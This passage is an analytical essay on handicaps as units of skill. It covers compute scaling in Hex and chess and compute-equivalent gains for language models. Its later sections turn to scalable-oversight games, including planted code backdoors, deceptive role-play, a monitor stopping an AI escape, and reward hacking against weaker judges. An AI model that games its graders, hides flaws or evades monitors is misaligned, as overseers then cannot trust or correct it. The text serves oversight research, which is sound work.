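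Between these limits, ten times as much compute adds 510 Elo points on every board. An agent with r times its opponent's compute therefore wins at odds of r^(510/400) = r^1.275 to 1.

| Compute ratio | Elo gap | Stronger agent's win rate | Win rate in the random-number game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 154 | 71% | 67% |
| 4 | 307 | 85% | 80% |
| 10 | 510 | 95% | 91% |
| 100 | 1,020 | 99.7% | 99% |

The last column comes from a toy model that Jones credits to Paul Christiano. Each player draws one random number for each unit of compute they have, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time, which matches Jones's summary of the Hex results. The match suggests that compute might give an agent a pool of strategies, with the better strategy winning, but Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds the same pattern in other games. *AlphaZero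 Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) mentions that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

Suppose one Hex agent beats another in 90% of games. The gap is 400 log₁₀ 9 ≈ 382 Elo points, so the weaker agent needs 10^(382/510) ≈ 5.6 times its training compute to match the stronger one. If it had trained with 10¹⁴ operations on a 9×9 board, the extra compute would raise its rating from −1,130 to −748.

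The equalizing ratio of 5.6 depends somewhat on how Jones calculated the ratings. Elo ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. To check whether this assumption distorted the results, Jones also rated every agent by its games against a single top agent. This gave a slope of 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, which lowers the ratio to 4.3. These ratings were noisier because weak agents almost never beat the top one.

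The formula also describes only the best agent at each level of compute. Any single network eventually stops improving with training, and a small one may stop far below perfect play. Training it 5.6 times as long might not improve it further, so the organizer would have to spend the extra compute on a larger network.

### Training or searching

An agent can also use more compute during the game, by looking further ahead. Jones's agents normally searched 64 positions per move, but Jones tested some of the 9×9 agents with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Ten times as much training compute made up for about 15 times less search. An agent with ten times the training compute could therefore search about 4 positions instead of 64 and be equally strong, while an agent with half the training compute would need to search about 145.

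If ten times the training compute is worth 510 Elo points, so is 15 times the search compute. That is about 154 points per doubling of training and about 130 per doubling of search. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, but suggests that this makes sense because search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position. Training is also done once, while search is repeated on every move. Adding search therefore takes less compute for a short match, but adding training may take less for an agent that will play millions of games.

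The benefit of search also levels off for any given network. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits one of Jones's search curves with a function that allows for such bends and can predict later parts of the curve from earlier ones. A fixed number of Elo points per doubling of search is therefore accurate only over a limited range, as is a fixed Elo value for a Go stone. KataGo's handicap setting, which counts doublings of playouts, has the same limitation.

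### Chess engines on slower hardware

Joshi's experiment with Leela playing without its queen gives a rough idea of how much strength a chess program gains from more search. If the reported win rates count draws as half a win, each doubling of the positions searched per move with the improved search gained Leela about 50 Elo points between 100 and 800 positions, and about 45 between 800 and 20,000. These gains are much smaller than in Hex, although results at queen odds may not carry over to even games.

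Slower hardware has a similar effect to a smaller search. An engine on a computer 100 times slower can examine only a hundredth as many positions in the same time, a loss of 6.6 doublings. At 45 to 50 points per doubling, this would lower its rating by 300 to 330 Elo points.

Each doubling of compute adds fewer Elo points when both sides are very strong, because more games end in draws. Suppose doubling an engine's search lets it win two thirds of the decisive games against its former self. Without draws, it would score 67%, a gain of 120 Elo points. If 80% of the games are drawn, it scores only 53%, a gain of 23 points. If 95% are drawn, the gain is 6 points. The extra search gives the same advantage in decisive games in all three cases, so a small Elo gap doesn't necessarily mean a small compute handicap would equalize two engines. At 6 points per doubling, closing even a 60-point gap would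 take ten doublings, or 1,024 times the compute.

An old computer can also help compare programs. If a new engine on a slow computer plays as well as an old engine on a fast one, the ratio of the computers' speeds measures how much the software has improved.

### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to techniques that improve a language model after its initial training, such as letting it use a calculator or asking it to reason step by step. These techniques improve scores on different tests by different amounts, and an extra 10% on a math test isn't comparable to an extra 10% on a knowledge test. Davidson and colleagues therefore ask how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement.

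Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and the same model with the technique scores p*. Let C′ be the training compute that a model without the technique would need to score p*. The *compute-equivalent gain* is then

C′ / C.

This is an equalizing handicap because it is the factor by which training compute must grow for the plain model to match the improved one. Both models should also divide their compute optimally between model size and training data.

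Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments, and usually obtained only lower bounds. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters produced 100 solutions to each math problem, and a second model trained as a checker chose the best one. This method beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold. The table gives some of their estimates.

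| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on facts, math and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on some tests, less on others | None | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a checker | Over 26 on a math test | 0.05% | 200 times |
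| An agent that plans and tests its code | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

The gain counts only training compute, so it can overstate the benefit of a technique that makes the model use much more compute to run. Part of the checker's gain probably comes from using 200 times as much compute per answer. In Hex, 200 times as much search would replace about 90 times as much training.

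The gain also depends on the test, and researchers may choose tests on which their technique does well. The 3,900 figure comes from human raters' preferences, which the training was designed to satisfy.

A technique's estimated gain may also be large because training compute barely helps on the test, even if the technique doesn't help much. For example, one way of training the checker raised the score on a math test by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times as much training compute had scored 20 points higher, so Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain at 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the larger model had scored only 10 points higher, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as a gain of 200^(8/10), or about 69. For one combination of techniques on a math test, a similar calculation gave a gain of 1,200,000, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible.

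### Algorithmic progress as a compute ratio

Researchers measure progress in training methods in the same way, by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same performance. For language models, performance usually means *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Over 11 years, halving every 5 months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 90 million, while halving every 14 months would reduce it by a factor of about 700.

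In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the gain, which they cite as 22,000-fold, to individual innovations. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, a type of network common before today's Transformers. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so compute ratios for separate improvements don't simply multiply. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test raised the total to only about 76.

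Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by scale. Suppose that with compute C, the old method's loss is aC^(−α) above the lowest achievable value and the new method's loss is bC^(−β) above it. When the new method uses compute C, the old one needs

(a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

times as much to reach the same loss. The ratio is constant only if α = β. If the new method improves faster with compute, so that β is larger, the handicap grows with the size of the training run. The ratio of hours between agents and human experts varied with the time budget for the same reason.

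In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to typical 2023 training runs gives a factor of 352 for the switch to Transformers alone. A better balance between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7, and innovations that help equally at every scale contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,360, still 6.5 times less than 22,000.

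The extrapolation is very long, because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The result is also sensitive to the LSTM's slope, and researchers have put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found in its appendix that changes in the slopes contributed very little to progress. But that analysis relied on historical models, and newer models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled comparison is better evidence that the ratio varies with scale, even if the figure of 3,360 is rough.

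The measured rate of progress also depends on which method the new one is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a *mixture of experts*, which activates only part of the network for each piece of text. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, the series' advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year. Its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, so that comparison shows no progress.

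*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the dependence on scale with an extreme model, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 has no effect unless T grows too. The paper also suggests another reading of Gundlach and colleagues' result. Researchers may have developed methods suited to large scales because they had growing amounts of compute. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have found more methods that work well at small scales.

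### Equal loss, unequal ability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain calculated for METR that, across 13 of these models, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

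This does not mean that algorithmic progress became seven times faster, because larger training runs also lower the loss. Separating the two effects would require knowing each model's training compute. The forum contributor gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and trained larger models in quick succession. The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI had changed how its models split text into units, though he doubts that the overall pattern is an error.

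A compute ratio that equalizes loss may also leave two models far apart in ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

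In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated this effect for downloadable reasoning models. Among those with equal loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores in the whole group (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a ratio based on loss misses about half of recent progress.

### Gaps that compute can't close

More compute doesn't always produce an even match. In Joshi's queen-odds tests, Leela's ordinary search stayed below 50% at every search size, and only changing the search method closed the gap.

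Some improvements may have no compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues give no figure for agents that use a language model to play Minecraft or run chemistry experiments, because a language model on its own can't do these tasks. A larger model would still have no way to move the laboratory equipment.

In other cases an equalizing handicap exists in theory but is too large for anyone to supply. In Jones's fit, the compute needed for perfect play at Hex grows sevenfold each time the board's side grows by one cell. A 9×9 board takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a single graphics card can perform in a few hours. If the trend continued to a 25×25 board, which is far outside the range Jones tested, perfect play would take about 5 × 10²⁹ operations, or about 25,000 times the estimate of GPT-4's training compute that Davidson and colleagues use.

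If the weaker system still loses with the largest budget available, the experiment gives only a lower bound on the equalizing ratio. A larger budget might be enough if the system's win rate is still rising with each doubling of compute. If the win rate has levelled off, the system probably needs a larger network, a better search method or new tools rather than more compute.

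## Overseer and overseen model in oversight games

When a company trains its most capable AI model yet, every available grader may be weaker than the model. People often do the grading, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tasks are outgrowing what people can evaluate. AI graders can also be weaker than the model they grade. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) considers it natural for a developer to let its previous model judge the next one, which makes the judge the weaker of the two.

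Grading errors matter because training reinforces whatever the overseer (the person or model that checks the work) approves. If the overseer regularly accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the overseen model learns to give such answers more often. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Oversight becomes a game once each side has a defined way to win. For example, the overseer might win by spotting a wrong answer, and the overseen model by getting one accepted. The overseer then has a win rate, so one can ask how much weaker it can be than the overseen model and still win half the time.

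### A rating for each role

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play several games of this kind against each other. Each model got two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as overseen model, because the roles call for different skills and the rules may favour one of them.

Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with the models' general ratings, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a curve with a floor and a ceiling. A model with a general rating g below some value g₁ can't really play the game, so its game rating stays at the floor. A model above a second value g₂ already plays as well as the game allows. In between, the game rating rises in a straight line:

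game rating = floor + slope × (g − g₁).

They tested this on a version of Nim in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by raising the count to 1 and then bringing it to 6, 11, 16 and 21 on later turns. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs' ratings had the expected floor, slope and ceiling. The fit was looser among weaker models, perhaps because Arena votes partly measure which answers people like.

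The test also shows why an equalizing handicap may not exist. If both programs play perfectly, the first player always wins, and giving the second player a more capable model doesn't change the result. The game can be even only if the first player's program plays imperfectly.

### Four oversight games

The four main games imitate different kinds of oversight. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a flaw that another model planted in a program. In Wargames, a third model tells a story in which a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping. The villagers, judge, reviewer and monitor are the overseers.

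| Game | Overseer's rating as general rating rises | Overseen model's rating as general rating rises | Best success rate at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The flat line for debaters is encouraging because it suggests that a judge doesn't do worse when the debaters are more persuasive. Engels and colleagues expected this, since debate is adversarial. On BoolQ, one of the four question sets they tried, the judge's line was also mostly flat, so a better judge didn't help much there.

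Backdoor Code has the opposite pattern. Even the strongest overseen models barely won half their games against the weakest reviewers, but the overseen models' rating rises much faster than the reviewers'. Stronger overseen models were more likely to produce a flawed program that met the game's other requirements, but they were no better at hiding the flaws.

The slopes show how the balance shifts as models improve, but they don't show the starting balance. Debate and Wargames, for example, have similar slopes but very different success rates. The starting balance depends partly on the rules, such as the number of villagers, so a designer can change it. Engels and colleagues recommend games in which the overseer starts ahead and also gains more from general ability than the overseen model does.

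The last column gives success rates that Engels and colleagues calculated for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's success rate is the product of the win rates at each step. The table shows the result for the best number of steps. One option is a single step across the whole gap, so the overseer's win rate in a single game can't be higher than the figure in the table. At a 400-point gap, the overseer would therefore need at least 323 more game-rating points to win half its games in Mafia, and at least 394 more in Wargames.

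These figures are also extrapolated. A summary of the study, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, lists general ratings for the models from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The 400-point results assume that the fitted lines continue beyond that gap. On the same assumption, success rates fall towards zero at gaps of around 1,000 points. The models were prompted to deceive, so the results may understate what a model trained to deceive could do. They also role-played an escape, which is very different from attempting a real one.

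### When the handicap is constant

The slopes determine whether a single number can describe each game, as in "the overseer can be 200 points weaker".

Let x be the overseer's general rating and y the overseen model's. On the sloping parts of the curves, the overseer's game rating is a + αx and the overseen model's is b + βy. The contest is even when

a + αx = b + βy.

Solving for x and subtracting y gives the gap at the even point:

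x − y = (b − a)/α + (β/α − 1)y.

If α = β, the last term disappears and the gap is (b − a)/α at every level. Otherwise, the gap changes as the models get stronger. Ratios of hours and of compute are likewise constant when both sides gain equally from more of the resource.

Engels and colleagues illustrate nested oversight with made-up games. In one, both slopes are 1, and the overseen model is 500 points above the overseer in general rating and 300 above it in game rating. Setting both of the overseer's ratings to zero gives a = 0 and b = −200. The gap at the even point is then −200, so the overseer can always be 200 points weaker in general rating and still have an even chance of winning.

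In the second game, the overseer's slope is 1, the overseen model's slope is 2, and the model is 2,000 points ahead on both scales. Here b = −2,000, and the gap at the even point is y − 2,000.

| Overseen model's general rating | Overseer's general rating at the even point | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | −500 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 3,000 | +500 |

In the first row, the overseer can be 1,000 points weaker and still win half the time, but by the last row it has to be 500 points stronger to do so. Assuming that the handicap measured in the first row would stay the same would be badly wrong two or three generations later. In Backdoor Code, as in this game, the overseen model's slope is steeper than the overseer's.

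A flat line for the overseen model, as in Debate, is the extreme case in the other direction. With β = 0, the game is even when the judge's rating reaches (b − a)/α, regardless of the debaters' rating, so the gap between judge and debaters is irrelevant. Unless the slopes are equal, the same gap gives different results at different points on the scale, so a success rate "at a 400-point gap" is incomplete.

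Nested oversight helps in both made-up games, but only slightly in the first. A direct check across the 500-point gap succeeds 15% of the time, and a chain of two steps raises this to 18%. With three steps, the overseer has a 55% chance of winning each one but has to win all three, so the overall success rate falls to 16%. In the second game, a direct check succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, while the best chain, with 11 steps, succeeds about 8% of the time.

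### Giving the overseer an advantage

In practice nobody can simply add 200 points to an overseer's general rating, so the advantage has to come from something else, such as information, more overseers or a better procedure.

In early debate experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and debate led to better verdicts than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that this advantage shrinks if the judge can read the passage too. Some of debate's benefit in those experiments therefore came from the debaters quoting the passage, and showing the passage to the judge would be a simpler way to get that benefit.

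Adding overseers helped people but not AI models in a study by Carro and colleagues. Groups of people who read a debate and then cast weighted votes raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the group procedures significantly improved the accuracy of AI panels, and neither did adding more judges. One possible reason is that similar models make similar mistakes, which voting can't remove. When panels of identical models discussed the answer, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often if they were right than if they were wrong. The reverse was true in more diverse panels.

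A third kind of help is to make the stronger model's work easier to check. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Kirchner and others that used *prover–verifier* training, which repeatedly trains a model, the prover, to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. In terms of the ratings, this raises the overseer's chances without making it more capable. But the training rewards reasoning that is easy to follow, which is different from rewarding correct conclusions.

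Debate uses the overseen model's own strength to help the judge. Elasky and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Saunders and others that larger models' answers are harder to criticize, but larger models are also better critics. If the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the answer, the judge gets more help as the answers become harder to criticize. A fixed advantage, such as an extra hour or a second reviewer, doesn't grow in this way.

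Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate during training. They trained one model both to solve math problems and to act as a critic, arguing that the solutions were wrong. A weaker model, which was not updated during training, judged whether each answer was correct. On its own, the judge could solve about 66% of the problems.

Without a critic, the stronger model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the modest gain in peak accuracy, because in real use nobody would have the true answers needed to tell when to stop training.

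They also weakened the judge further. Reward hacking set in faster, but an additional round of debate compensated for it. This comes close to measuring an equalizing handicap in rounds of debate, but the extra round makes a weaker judge equal to a stronger judge, not to the model they oversee.

Kenton and colleagues also had to handicap the critic. They limited critiques to 150 words because a critic that could write as much as it wanted came to win almost every debate. The limit balanced the game, but it also prevented critics from properly explaining complicated errors.

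### Varying the gap between judge and debaters

The experiments suggest that how much debate helps depends on the judge's strength, whereas a fixed gain in rating points would help all judges about equally.

A 2024 study, also led by Kenton, had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks than in the hidden-passage experiments. Carro and colleagues report that debate without hidden information also didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly.

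Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that would explain such mixed results. In their version, one model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. They compared five pairs of models, with consultancy as the baseline.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Judge's gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
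| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |

The gain is in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and wrong ones. The second and third gains could be due to chance.

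The gap in solving ability didn't predict which pairs gained from debate. The first two pairs had almost the same gap, about 9 percentage points, but only one gained. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong answers, and the judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But the result suggests that a general rating is the wrong scale for choosing a handicap, since a judge could be far behind the critic at solving problems but close to it at recognizing correct solutions.

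Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in this experiment, so one critique gave most of the benefit with fewer rounds. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, an extra round did help a weakened judge. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Elasky and colleagues tested fixed models rather than training them. But they do mean that a round of debate doesn't offset the same capability gap in every setting.

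The best procedure also seems to depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) kept the advisers the same, varied the judge, and compared debate with a cooperative format in which the advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse for stronger ones. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find it easier to verify a consensus than to judge a debate, while stronger judges learn from the conflict.

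Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. The topics were obscure scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. People gained more from debate than either model did, but they were still far less accurate than both and not much better than guessing.

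### How much an honest debater has to compute

The debaters in these experiments had equal abilities, but a dishonest debater might have far more compute than an honest one. Theorists have worked out when this would matter.

The first formal results on debate, from 2018, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. The judge could settle extremely hard problems, but only with help from an honest debater who might need more compute than exists. *Doubly efficient* debate, introduced in 2023, removes this requirement. Elasky and colleagues summarize it as a protocol in which the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, while the dishonest one gains nothing from exponential resources. Polynomial computation grows as a fixed power of the problem's size n. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

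In this setting, the contest is fair as long as the honest debater has enough compute to make its own argument, however much its opponent has. In board games such as Hex, by contrast, the player with more compute keeps gaining an edge until play is perfect.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes one such protocol. A debater goes through a long computation and states a probability for each next step. The opponent can challenge any of these claims, and the judge settles only the disputed one. Both sides do a manageable amount of work, and the judge can oversee a computation too long for the judge to carry out.

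The judge's time is a resource too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits of a debate a judge must read. Suppose the computation consists of m simple operations, each with two inputs. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other names one that is wrong. The judge reads the number of that operation, which takes log₂ m bits, and then its claimed result and its two inputs, which take three more. The total is

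log₂ m + 3.

For a computation of about a million operations (2²⁰), the judge reads 23 bits. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit, so the judge can check a much longer computation by reading a few more bits.

This result assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never misjudges the disputed step, and both assumptions are doubtful in practice. A dishonest debater can also build an argument so complicated that the honest one, despite knowing it is wrong, can't find the error in a reasonable time. *Prover–estimator* debate, from 2025, was designed to address this problem of obfuscated arguments. One side splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to locate the flaw. Under certain assumptions about how stable these estimates are, the honest side needs only about as much compute as its opponent.

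### Why an even score is not enough

An even win rate is a good place to measure a capability gap because the estimate is most precise there. It is a poor safety target because an overseer that wins half the time misses half of what it is supposed to catch. It is a worse target still in Debate, where a judge can pick the right side half the time by tossing a coin, so an even score is no better than having no oversight.

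To win a share p of the games, the overseer needs a lead in game rating of

400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

The first made-up game, in which both slopes are 1 and the even point is 200 points below the overseen model, has the following requirements.

| Overseer's success rate | Lead in game rating | Overseer's general rating compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 200 below |
| 90% | 382 | 182 above |
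| 99% | 798 | 598 above |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 1,000 above |
| 99.999% | 2,000 | 1,800 above |

An overseer that can be 200 points weaker than the model it oversees and still get an even score has to be about 600 points stronger to be 99% reliable. If the overseer's slope were only one half, it would need twice as many points of general rating to close any given shortfall. If its curve reached its ceiling before the shortfall was closed, no increase in general rating would be enough.

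The standard in the last row has a precedent in aviation. Engels and colleagues mention that American regulators require aircraft to have fewer than one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. An hour of flight isn't equivalent to one check of a model's work, but the comparison shows how far an even score falls short of the safety people expect from other dangerous technologies.

Nobody has tested the Elo formula for oversight across rating gaps this large, and the tested models' general ratings span only 274 points. Even in chess, which has decades of results, favourites with a 400-point lead score a few percentage points less than the official rating table predicts. If the formula errs in the same direction for oversight, the requirements in the table are too low.

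Measuring high reliability directly takes many games. Engels and colleagues ran 50 wargames for each pair of models. If an overseer won all 50, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 games without a failure, and below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Nested oversight requires each step to be even more reliable, because five steps that each succeed 99% of the time will all succeed only 95% of the time.

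A single win rate also doesn't show which mistakes the overseer makes. A judge who rejects more answers will catch more wrong ones but also reject more correct ones. For training, Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer worse, since it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

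These calculations assume that the overseen model stays the same, but it changes if it is trained on the overseer's verdicts. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the same judge became steadily worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones as the model learned what the judge would accept. A judge that is right 99% of the time before training may therefore be much less reliable afterwards, because training will make the cases it gets wrong more common.

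## What the cases share and where the handicap stops measuring skill

Training a model against a judge changes the handicap that would even the score, even though the judge's own skill stays the same. To work as a unit of skill, a handicap has to meet six conditions:

1. More of it always helps the side that receives it.
2. Some amount of it makes the contest even.
3. One unit is worth the same at every level of play.
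4. Handicaps add up. If A can give B two stones and B can give C two stones, A can give C four.
5. The result doesn't depend on which opponent the players face.
6. The handicap leaves the tested skill unchanged.

The first two are enough to define an even point for one pair of players, but comparing pairs takes the whole list.

| Case | More always helps | Even point exists | Same worth at every level | Adds up | Same against any opponent | Same skill tested |
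|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go stones between people | Yes | Yes, with komi | In ranks, not in Elo | Roughly, up to four stones | Mostly | Mostly |
| Shogi pieces | Usually | Often between two steps | No | Unknown | Depends on study | Partly |
| Golf strokes | Yes | Yes | After correcting for the course | Yes, on one course | Yes, but field size matters | Yes |
| Go stones against programs | Yes | Probably two to five stones | Unknown | Unknown | No | Partly, safe play pays |
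| Chess pieces against engines | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | No, odds training matters | Partly, exchanges pay |
| Time or money for research | Until scores level off | On some tasks | Only with equal slopes | Unknown | Varies by task | Mostly |
| Compute | Up to the network's limit | Not always | Nearly, in Hex | In Hex, not across methods | Nearly, in Hex | Mostly |
| Overseer's rating points | Up to a ceiling | Not in every game | Only with equal slopes | Unknown | Changes with training | Depends on the procedure |

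Golf comes closest to meeting all six conditions, because golfers barely affect each other's play. In Go, a handicap stone is worth a constant number of ranks but not a constant number of Elo points, so whether a unit is constant can depend on the scale.

### A formal test of adding up

Length is easy to measure because two rods laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths. Nobody can join two players into one this way. Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, recall that psychologists once concluded for this reason that they could rank mental abilities but not measure them.

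In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a way around the problem, *additive conjoint measurement*. It requires two quantities that jointly affect a third, as skill and handicap affect the win rate. If we can stretch or compress the win-rate scale so that every result is the sum of one number for the player and one for the handicap, then skill and handicap share a common unit.

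There is a way to check this without finding the right scale. Suppose three players, with A the weakest and C the strongest, each play many games against the same opponent. They play without a handicap, with two stones and with four. These made-up win rates pass the test:

| | No stones | Two stones | Four stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 24% | 50% |
| B | 19% | 43% | 70% |
| C | 36% | 64% | 85% |

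A wins 24% of games with two stones and B wins 19% with none, so two stones more than make up for the gap between A and B. B wins 70% with four stones and C wins 64% with two, so two extra stones more than make up for the gap between B and C. If the effects of stones and skill add, four stones must make up for the whole gap between A and C. They do, since A wins 50% with four stones and C wins 36% with none.

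This condition is called *double cancellation*, after the algebra behind it. Let a, b and c be the players' skills, and let x, y and z be the worth of no stones, two stones and four stones. The two comparisons are

a + y ≥ b + x and b + z ≥ c + y.

Adding them puts b and y on both sides. Cancelling both leaves

a + z ≥ c + x.

Now change a single entry:

| | No stones | Two stones | Four stones |
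|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 24% | 30% |
| B | 19% | 43% | 70% |
| C | 36% | 64% | 85% |

Extra stones still help everyone, and the better player still does better in every column. But A with four stones now wins only 30%, less than C with none, so the table fails the test. The third and fourth stones help B a lot and A hardly at all, perhaps because A doesn't know how to use them. Stretching the scale can't fix this, because the test uses only the order of the win rates.

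For the same reason, Go stones could pass the test without having a fixed Elo value.

A table must pass the test to have an additive scale, but passing doesn't guarantee one. Perline and colleagues mention a published table that passes and still has no additive scale. Larger tables allow a stricter test, because one can check every choice of three players and three handicaps. Ten players and nine handicaps give 10,080 such choices, and the share that fails measures how far the data are from additive.

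Sampling error in the win rates is a bigger problem, because the theory assumes exact values. With 100 games per entry, the difference between 30% and 36% has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, so the failure above could easily be luck. With 1,000 games per entry, the standard error falls to 2.1 points. Ordinary server records also leave most of the table empty, because players usually get the handicap that suits the gap between them. To fill it, an organizer would have to assign unsuitable handicaps on purpose.

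The *Rasch model*, which psychologists use for test scores, allows for chance. In this model, the logarithm of a person's odds of answering a question correctly is the person's ability plus the question's easiness. If handicaps replace the questions and everyone faces the same opponent, this is the Elo formula with a fixed value for each handicap. *Fundamental Measurement* quotes a 1977 paper in which Brogden pointed out that data fitting the Rasch model also satisfy the cancellation condition.

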